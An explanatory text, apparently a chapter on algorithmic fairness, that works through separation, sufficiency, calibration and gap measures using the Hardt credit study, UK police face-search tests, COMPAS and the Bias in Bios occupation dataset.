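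These adjustments have drawbacks that an error count leaves out. Two applicants with the same score can get different decisions at random, even if they belong to the same group. They can also get different decisions because they belong to different groups, which may be illegal. Since 1991, for example, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Full separation also requires predictions for the better-predicted group to be as poor as those for the other group, so some of its members who would have been correctly selected are rejected.

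Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted classifier is close to the best classifier that satisfies the condition. That classifier may still be poor, so they advise developers to look for better features and more data first, and to use the adjustment only when neither is available.

### Hardt and colleagues' credit study

To estimate the costs on real data, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Label 1 means that the person did not default, where defaulting means failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account within the next 18 to 24 months.

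At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account. The researchers therefore assumed a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, approving someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid. They then calculated the lender's most profitable thresholds under five policies.

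| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Independence | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable policies, Black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. A single threshold for everyone does not use race but still produces a large TPR gap. Under independence, Black non-defaulters qualified more easily than other non-defaulters.

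Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of the cost of independence. Separation cost 19.8%. The scores predicted default most accurately for white people, but under separation the lender could not use that accuracy. The lender also lent more cautiously, which made loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers in every group.

The study used old records, and no lender tried the policies. The profit figures depend on the assumed break-even point. The study also counts defaults on any account, which are far more common than defaults on a new loan (around 2% at the same cut-off). Hardt and colleagues chose this broader outcome because it shows the difference between separation and equal opportunity more clearly. For these reasons, the ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages.

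### Police face search in the UK

In a face search, a false match can turn an uninvolved person into a suspect, so the FPR gap is the main concern. UK police compare images from sources such as CCTV with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The program tested was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID.

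The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of nearly 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each gender in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database (label 1), and in 3,914 the person was not (label 0). The program gives each possible match a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold. The TPR here is the share of label-1 searches that returned the right person among the top two candidates. The FPR is the share of label-0 searches that returned any candidate.

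| Threshold | TPR: Asian | TPR: Black | TPR: White | FPR: Asian | FPR: Black | FPR: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

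The threshold determines whether separation fails on TPR or on FPR. At 0.90 no group has any false positives, but the TPR is 11 percentage points lower for Black people than for Asian people. At 0.80 the TPRs are within a percentage point of each other, but the FPRs are far apart. The gaps are smallest overall at 0.85, where the laboratory judged the differences in FPR not statistically significant.

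As with selection rates, the difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions. As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the Black and White FPRs grows from 5.5 to 39.4 percentage points, while their ratio shrinks from about 140 to 4.4. The larger ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the White rate at 0.80 is as large as the rate itself, but the gap at that threshold is still statistically significant (p < 0.001).

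The average FPR for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.80, the FPR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so nearly all the false positives among Black people came from searches for women.

A false match directly harms the person the program returns from the database, but the denominator of the false positive rate counts the unknown people in the search images. The person returned usually, but not always, has the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the search image. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate in label-0 searches. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest numbers, the shares became 9% and 29%. Whom the police search for can thus affect who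 is falsely matched more than the program's bias does.

The rates don't directly predict wrongful arrests, because the volunteers' photographs were generally of good quality and the test did not include the officers who review the candidates.

Police leaders had known about the problem for over a year before the results came out. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office gives a TPR of over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's test, the TPR was that high only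 at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the FPR gaps are large.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test, the new program has accurate settings with no significant demographic variation. But in March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police were still using the old program outside a pilot and whether they would have to keep the new one to those settings. On 4 November, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

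The Home Office had argued that human review protects the public from the bias. In a report published the following week, the police inspectorate found that this safeguard sometimes failed. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on possible matches without enough corroboration. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

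## Sufficiency: gaps in precision, and calibration

Separation compares people who have the same label. Sufficiency compares people who receive the same prediction, and requires them to be equally likely to have label 1 whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | group A, Ŷ = r) = P(Y = 1 | group B, Ŷ = r) for r = 0 and r = 1

The two sides are the groups' precisions when r = 1 and their FORs when r = 0. A yes-or-no classifier that selects some but not all of each group therefore satisfies sufficiency exactly when its precision gap and its FOR gap are both zero.

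Classifier 2 meets the condition. In both groups, 80% of the people it selects would complete the course, and so would 5% of the people it turns down. Once we know its decision about an applicant, learning the applicant's group doesn't change our estimate of their chance of completing the course.

Equal precision alone is called predictive parity. Sufficiency also requires the FOR to be equal across groups. Suppose the college keeps Classifier 2's decisions for group B but selects only 300 people from group A, 240 of whom would finish. Precision is still 0.80 in both groups. But 260 of the 700 people it turns down in A would have finished, so the FOR is 0.37 in A and 0.05 in B.

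Precision, FOR and the base rate are linked. Within a group,

base rate = selection rate × precision + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

For group A under Classifier 2, the base rate is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50. The base rate is a weighted average of precision and the false omission rate, so it always lies between them.

In lending, precision is also easier to check than FOR, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, point out that these missing outcomes also make separation hard to verify, since calculating its error rates requires labels for all applicants.

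The terms vary between papers. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use "predictive parity" to mean equal precision and equal false omission rates together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses it to mean equal precision alone, and uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency of a score.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

A score satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score are equally likely to have label 1 in every group:

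P(Y = 1 | group A, score = s) = P(Y = 1 | group B, score = s) for every s

Calibration within groups also requires this shared frequency to equal the score, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have label 1.

A score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. If 50% of the people who score 0.7 have label 1 in each group, that is consistent with sufficiency, but calibration would require 70%. Replacing each score with the observed frequency of label 1 among people with that score calibrates it. Sufficiency also doesn't require people who are more likely to have label 1 to get higher scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that subtracting each person's true probability from 1 gives a score that satisfies sufficiency but ranks everyone in reverse order.

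A score can also be calibrated for the population as a whole but not within groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, score 0.5, and 60 of those in A and 40 of those in B have label 1. Half of the 200 people have label 1, as the score implies, but the score is too low for A and too high for B.

Finally, a score that is calibrated within groups can fail predictive parity once the college applies a threshold. Suppose the college's applicants have only three possible scores, and that each score is exactly right in both groups:

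| Score | People in group A | Of whom would finish | People in group B | Of whom would finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 800 | 80 |

If the college selects everyone who scores at least 0.5, precision is 0.77 in A and 0.60 in B. With a calibrated score, precision is the average score of the people selected. Two thirds of those selected from A score 0.9, compared with a quarter of those selected from B, so A's average is higher. Chouldechova remarks that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity. This can happen because the groups' scores may be spread differently above the cut-off.

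Raising the threshold to select only people who score 0.9 makes precision 0.90 in both groups. The same problem then appears below the threshold, where the false omission rate is 0.23 in A and 0.16 in B.

Predictive parity can also hold when the score is not sufficient, because errors at different scores can cancel out. Suppose that in each group 100 people score 0.6 and 100 score 0.8, and that the college selects them all. In group A, 60 of those who scored 0.6 and 80 of those who scored 0.8 would finish, while in group B, 70 would finish at each score. Precision is 0.70 in both groups, although people with the same score finish at different rates in A and B.

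Unlike sufficiency, independence and separation always carry over from a score to the decisions at a single threshold. To satisfy sufficiency, the college generally has to adjust its decisions by group, and Benger and Ligett devised a procedure that finds the best way to do so for scores with a limited number of values. In the example, the college would admit everyone who scores 0.9 and hold a lottery among those who score 0.5:

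| Whom the college selects | Precision, A | Precision, B | FOR, A | FOR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Scores of 0.9 only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Scores of 0.9, plus a lottery at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The lottery doesn't increase the expected number of mistakes, because at a score of 0.5, admitting and rejecting are equally likely to be wrong. But applicants with that score have a 67% chance of admission if they are in group A and an 11% chance if they are in group B.

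### The case for sufficiency

If the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in different groups, a decision maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, differed in this way for women and men in Broward County, Florida. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A judge who treated everyone with a 7 alike would be too harsh on women. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some judges mentally discount women's scores for this reason. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court upheld the use of gender in 2016.

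Rounding cannot explain why women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. When a developer sorts precise probabilities into a few categories, two groups in the same category can have different average risks, because one group's members may cluster near the top of the category. But the resulting discrepancy never exceeds one category, and the difference here is two.

This argument supports sufficiency for scores more than for decisions. A judge or admissions officer who has a sufficient score can ignore the group and treat equal scores equally. Making the yes-or-no decisions sufficient as well can require using the group to treat equal scores differently. In the lottery, for example, applicants with the same score and the same chance of finishing get different odds of admission.

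### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

Developers usually train a model without any fairness constraint, to minimise its average loss, a penalty that grows as scores get further from the labels. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to 100 women, 40 of whom have label 1, and to 100 men, 60 of whom do. Changing the scores to 0.4 for the women and 0.6 for the men would reduce the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. Training therefore tends to remove differences between groups in how often people with the same score have label 1, if the model can distinguish the groups.

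Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this tendency into a guarantee. Their calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual frequency of label 1 among people in the same group with the same score. Their sufficiency gap is the average distance between that frequency and the frequency among everyone with the same score. The excess loss is the difference between the model's loss and that of the best possible score, which uses all the features and the group. For squared error, they prove that

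calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

and that the same limit applies to the sufficiency gap. In the example with 100 women and 100 men, the excess loss is 0.01, so the limit is 0.4. The actual calibration gap is 0.1, well within it.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups, so a model can be very accurate overall and still be badly calibrated for a small minority. Within a single group, the limit is 2 × √(excess loss / the group's share of the population). With an excess loss of 0.0001, the limit is 0.03 for a group that makes up half of the population but 0.2 for one that makes up 1%.

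Training can leave a large gap because there is too little data or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. The group may also affect the outcome without being recognisable from the features, and then more data of the same kind will not help. COMPAS's scores for women fit this case, since the program ignores gender and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the Adult dataset, which records 14 features of 48,842 people and whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that outputs probabilities) and compared its scores with the actual frequency of high earners, separately by gender and by race. The scores were close to calibrated for every group. Leaving out gender or race made calibration only slightly worse, probably because the other features supplied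 most of the same information. Even without that feature, the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth of the scores. This is a lenient test, because intervals can overlap when the true frequencies differ.

In a further, more persuasive experiment, adding training data shrank the sufficiency gap, which approached zero for race, but did not reduce the separation gap. Removing features or forcing the model to be simpler widened the sufficiency gap again.

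Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, so passing a calibration test is weak evidence that a developer has done anything about fairness. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard only where one would expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair.

Calibration also does not show that a score is accurate. The college could give everyone their group's base rate as a score, 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. These scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but with a threshold of 0.4 the college would admit everyone in A and no one in B.

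### Discriminating with calibrated scores

A lender can exploit this weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants. Black and white people in the same zip code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are more common. The bank scores applicants by zip code alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. In the zip code where most Black applicants live, 20% of people default. Half of the residents have steady incomes and good credit histories, and 5% of them default, compared with 35% of the others. A bank that used this information would lend to the first half. But this bank uses only the zip code, so it gives everyone there a risk score of 20% and refuses them all. The scores are still calibrated within groups, because 20% of the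 Black residents and 20% of the white residents default.

The bank loses money by turning away good borrowers, which is one sign that it is not simply maximising profit. The method resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods to exclude minorities.

Ignoring information can also protect a favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes an official who wants to release all white defendants while appearing neutral. In the example, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. He uses prior arrests and other details to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. Every score is accurate on average and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet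 the official detains the Black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants.

An auditor who has only the scores and labels cannot detect either scheme. Scores may bunch around a group's average because someone discarded useful information or because no better information existed. To tell which, the auditor needs the features to check whether a model that uses all of them separates good risks from bad ones more accurately.

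Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that the makers of risk scores had ignored relevant information on purpose, but warned that carelessness could have the same effect. Their own standard model, which did not use race, predicted violent reoffending in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS. It gave a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

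### When equal precision excludes the best candidates

The bank in the zip-code example satisfies calibration in order to discriminate. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) shows that a well-meaning rule requiring equal precision can also have perverse results. In one of its simulations, a bank earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so it expects to profit from lending to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. It serves a large group with a base rate of 0.39 and a group a tenth of the size with a base rate of 0.60. A threshold of 0.30 for everyone gives a precision of 0.51 in the large group and 0.63 in the small one.

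To equalise precision, the bank can relax its standard for the small group. But even if it lends to everyone in that group, precision only falls to the base rate, 0.60. To match this, the large group would need a threshold of 0.44, and the bank would lose all the profitable borrowers between 0.30 and 0.44.

The bank can bring the small group's precision below its base rate only by rejecting people who are likely to repay. It gives up the fewest loans if it rejects those most likely to repay, because they raise precision the most. The precision of the remaining borrowers falls to 0.56, and the bank can then set a threshold of 0.37 for the large group.

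The profits below follow from the simulation's payoffs and distributions, for a large group of 10,000 people and a small group of 1,000. The last column shows what would happen if both groups had 1,000 people.

| Policy | Large group: lend if chance of repaying is | Small group: lend if chance of repaying is | Precision (large, small) | Profit | Profit with equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
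| No constraint | above 0.30 | above 0.30 | 0.51, 0.63 | 17,000 | 4,460 |
| Equal precision, best borrowers kept | above 0.44 | above 0.08 | 0.60, 0.60 | 15,200 | 4,230 |
| Equal precision, small group's best rejected | above 0.37 | below 0.84 | 0.56, 0.56 | 15,800 | 3,620 |

With the unequal group sizes, a bank that must equalise precision earns more by rejecting the small group's best borrowers. The people it rejects, about one in eight of that group, have an average repayment chance of 90%, while it lends to others who will almost certainly default. With equal group sizes, the bank earns more by accepting the best borrowers, because the other group is no longer large enough for its gains to outweigh the profits lost in this one.

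Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result and give a condition that rules it out. If the most profitable classifier without a fairness constraint has precision in every group at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, then the best classifier with equal precision still selects the people most likely to be positive in each group. The bank fails this condition because its precision of 0.51 in one group is below the highest base rate, 0.60. The college with three scores meets it when it selects people who score at least 0.5, since its lowest precision is 0.60 and the highest base rate is 0.50. Zeng and colleagues recommend a different fairness measure whenever the condition fails. The condition tends to hold when places are scarce or mistaken acceptances are costly, because only people well above the average are then worth selecting.

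Equal precision can also harm a disadvantaged group without excluding anyone's best candidates. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data and calculated whom a court should detain if it considered missing a reoffender ten times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. Without a constraint, the court would detain anyone with a risk above 15%, and precision would be 0.42 for white defendants and 0.50 for everyone else. To equalise precision, it would raise the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lower it to 5% for everyone else. It would then release a white defendant with a 20% risk but detain a Black defendant with a 10% risk. When they instead treated needless detention as ten times as bad as missing a reoffender, precision was almost equal without the constraint, and equalising it barely changed the thresholds.

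These results describe a decision maker who cares only about the total payoff and will do anything the constraint allows. A regulator could forbid the bank from rejecting a borrower while accepting someone from the same group who is less likely to repay. It could also require equal FORs, which the bank's policy would fail because about 90% of the people it rejects in the small group would have repaid, compared with 23% in the large group.

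Requiring full sufficiency does not entirely remove the problem. Baumann and colleagues show that, in every group but one, the most profitable policy then usually rejects some candidates while accepting others who are less likely to have the positive outcome, for example by drawing lots among people above a threshold. The exception is when the groups' best policies for a given precision produce the same FOR. A regulator would also struggle to enforce equal FORs in lending, because rejected applicants have no labels.

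## How gap measures differ from statistical criteria

A classifier either meets a statistical criterion or fails it. Independence, separation and sufficiency are conditions on whole distributions, so each can cover several rates at once. A gap measures how much a single rate differs between groups, so Classifier 2 can have a precision gap of zero and a TPR gap of 0.16.

Hardly any real classifier meets a criterion exactly, and random error would produce small gaps even in one that did. To compare classifiers, researchers have to turn each criterion into a number, and different ways of doing so can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

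A gap measure captures less of a criterion when there are many classes. Suppose a program sorts people into 28 occupations. Separation requires women and men with the same true occupation to have the same chance of each possible prediction, so 28 × 27 = 756 independent rates must match, and only 28 of them are TPRs. The program could recognise 70% of surgeons of each sex, but label the remaining women nurses and the remaining men physicians. The TPR gap for surgeons would be zero, but separation would fail. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that zero TPR gaps in every class guarantee separation only when there are two classes.

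### Differences, ratios and signs

A gap in any rate, including the selection rate, can be a difference or a ratio. In *fairmetrics*, Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) calculate both for a model that predicts which patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days. They trained it on 700 patients and tested it on 1,076.

| Rate | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted to die) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 2.12 |
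| Share of deaths missed (1 − TPR) | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.24 | 0.61 |
| FPR | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.67 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.94 |

The model misses a far larger share of the men who die than of the women who die, and this is the largest gap when measured as a difference. The largest gap as a ratio is in the FPR, which is 2.67 times as high for women as for men. But the size of the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts errors or correct classifications. The share of survivors classified correctly is 0.95 times as high for women as for men, which is close to parity.

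Ratios can also become infinite when an outcome is rare. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions that did not contain enough information to answer. Most models usually chose "unknown", so few answers favoured any group, and one fairness measure stayed near zero. Another, differential fairness, uses the logarithm of the ratio between two subgroups' rates, which is infinite if one of the rates is zero. On questions about race and social class, it was infinite for every model except Llama-3, which chose "unknown" least often. Neither result shows much about how the models treat people when they do give an answer.

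Signed gaps show which group is worse off, but they can cancel when added or averaged. In the earlier example, everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9. For thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, the selection rate is 50 percentage points higher in A. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it is 50 points higher in B. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the signed gap averages zero and the absolute gap averages 40 points.

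Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, recommend the absolute average. They prove that on a scale from 0 to 1 it is never smaller than the difference between the groups' average scores. It also equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, which is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to make the two distributions match. Here every score in one group would have to move by 0.4.

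However, this average depends on the score scale. A company could shrink it without changing anyone's rank by stretching the part of the scale where the groups' rates agree. Becker and colleagues therefore offer a second version that weights each threshold by how many people score near it. They also split the total into the parts that favour each group.

### Another group or the pooled population

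Some measures compare two groups with each other, and others compare each group with the pooled population. For example, Classifier 1 selects 50% of group A, 32% of group B and 41% of the pooled population. The gap between the groups is 18 percentage points, but each group is 9 points from the pooled rate.

The pooled rate also depends on group sizes. If A had 1,800 applicants and B had 200, Classifier 1 would select 48.2% of all applicants. Group A's selection rate would then be 1.8 points from the pooled rate and group B's would be 16.2 points from it, although the classifier treats both groups as before.

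*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) reviews 146 papers on bias in language technology and shows that 22 of the 26 extrinsic metrics it finds are versions of three general ones. Suppose three groups with equal numbers of label-1 people have TPRs of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

| General metric | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | averages the differences between all pairs of groups | 0.13 |
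| Background comparison | averages each group's difference from a reference, here the pooled rate | 0.07 |
| Multi-group comparison | applies one function to all the groups at once, here the highest rate minus the lowest | 0.20 |

Czarnowska and colleagues then tested the metrics on classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, using template sentences that mention different groups of people. The choice of rate mattered most. For sentences about cis people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth), a metric built on false negatives showed a prominent bias while one built on false positives showed none, because the classifier made its extra mistakes only on positive sentences.

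Czarnowska and colleagues also found errors in how metrics combine groups. Two influential metrics add up each group's distance from the pooled rate without dividing by the number of groups. If each group is 0.05 from the pooled rate, the total is 0.10 for two groups and 0.40 for eight. Dividing by the number of groups fixes this, but an average can hide a large problem affecting only one group, so they want researchers to publish the result for each group as well.

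### Combining many classes

A classifier with many classes has a separate gap for each class. The table shows TPR gaps (women's rate minus men's) for four hypothetical classifiers on four occupations in which 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of people are women.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 10% women | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Gap, 30% women | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Gap, 70% women | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0 |
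| Gap, 90% women | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Absolute sum | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Largest absolute gap | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Root mean square | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with share of women | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.73 |

The signed sum is zero for P, Q and R because their gaps cancel. The absolute sum avoids this but grows with the number of classes. It is also the same for P and S, although P's gaps are spread over four occupations and S has one very large gap. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large gaps more weight.

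The correlation measures how consistently the gaps rise or fall with the share of women, not how large they are. It is 1.00 for both P and Q, although P's gaps are ten times as large as Q's. It is zero for R, whose gaps show no such trend, even though they have the largest absolute sum.

Pooling occupations before calculating the gap can also hide large differences. Suppose a test set has 100 female and 100 male nurses, and 100 female and 100 male surgeons. A classifier correctly classifies 90% of the female nurses and 60% of the male nurses, but 60% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male surgeons. Overall, it correctly classifies 75% of both the women and the men, so the pooled gap is zero, while the root mean square of the two occupations' gaps is 0.30.

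### Measuring a criterion with a divergence

Instead of choosing one rate, researchers can measure how much the whole distributions differ. Studies of language models often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

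For independence, P is the distribution of predictions in one group and Q is the distribution in the pooled population. Under Classifier 1 the pooled selection rate is 0.41, so

group A: 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.41) + 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.59) = 0.0165

group B: 0.32 × ln(0.32 / 0.41) + 0.68 × ln(0.68 / 0.59) = 0.0172

The sum, about 0.034 nats, is the classifier's independence score. For separation, the calculation compares predictions among people with the same label and adds up the results for every label and group. For sufficiency, it compares labels among people with the same prediction. The three classifiers get these totals:

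| Classifier | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.344 |

A zero means that the classifier meets the criterion, but other values are harder to interpret. For small gaps, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. Classifier 2's selection gap is 2.2 times Classifier 1's (40 points against 18), but its independence total is about five times as large. The totals also don't show which group is worse off, and they can't be compared across columns, because independence adds two divergences here while separation and sufficiency each add four. With 28 occupations, independence would still add two, while the other criteria would each add 56.

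Sufficiency is also difficult to measure when a classifier never predicts a label for one group. If it never labels a man a dietitian, the distribution of true occupations among men with that prediction is undefined. According to the documentation for *fairness_metrics* in AllenNLP, a software library that many researchers used for these calculations, the result in such cases is "NaN" (not a number). Orgad and colleagues switched to the Wasserstein distance for sufficiency because their classifier never predicted some occupations for one of the genders, so their sufficiency figures are on a different scale from their independence and separation figures. The Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between outcomes, which is obvious for scores but not for occupations.

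### Predicting occupations from biographies

Much of this work uses the *Bias in Bios* dataset, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built to study gender bias in automated recruiting. They searched a large archive of web pages for biographies that began with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and found 397,340 in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the dataset covers only women and men. The classifier must predict the occupation from the rest of the biography.

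For three kinds of classifier, the TPR gap in each occupation was strongly correlated with the share of women in that occupation, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.86. The classifiers recognised women less often than men in occupations with few women, and the reverse was true in occupations with few men.

One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it recognised.

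De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the smaller gender in an occupation has the lower TPR. The ratio of women to men among the recognised surgeons equals their ratio among all surgeons multiplied by 54.5 / 71. If a recruiter used the classifier to find candidates, and those candidates became the next pool, the share of women would shrink again. The researchers simulated ten such rounds, and the imbalance kept growing.

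Removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced the gaps and barely affected accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. A separate classifier correctly guessed the person's gender from the remaining text 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Words such as "women" and "husband" still provided some of the information about gender that the pronouns had provided.

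The study is good evidence that a classifier can reproduce an imbalance without explicit mention of gender, but it is weaker evidence about hiring, because recognising that someone is a surgeon is different from judging whether they are a good one.

### How the test set can reverse a result

Orgad and Belinkov used the same dataset to test how much the results depend on the mix of women and men in the test set. They trained one RoBERTa classifier on the original training data and evaluated it on three test sets. The first kept the original mix. They balanced the other two so that every occupation had as many women as men, by repeating biographies in the oversampled set and removing them in the subsampled set.

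In the table, "correlation" is the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation, and "sum" is the total of the absolute gaps over all 28 occupations.

| Metric | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
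| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR and FPR figures barely changed between test sets. The TPR sum stayed close to 2.35, which is an average gap of about 8 points per occupation. This is expected because the TPR for female nurses depends only on female nurses, and removing some of them at random should not change the share of them that the classifier labels correctly.

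The precision correlation changed sign on the balanced test sets. On the original test set, precision tended to be higher for women in occupations where women are common, but on the balanced sets it was higher for men in those occupations. The classifier was the same, so the change in base rates must have caused the reversal.

For example, suppose the test set has 1,000 female nurses and 100 male nurses, close to the real proportion in the dataset, along with 9,000 women and 9,000 men in other occupations. Suppose also, using invented error rates, that the classifier recognises 90% of the female nurses and 80% of the male nurses, and wrongly labels 1% of the other women and 0.2% of the other men as nurses.

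| Test set | Female nurses | Male nurses | Precision, women | Precision, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Oversampled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| Subsampled | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.32 |

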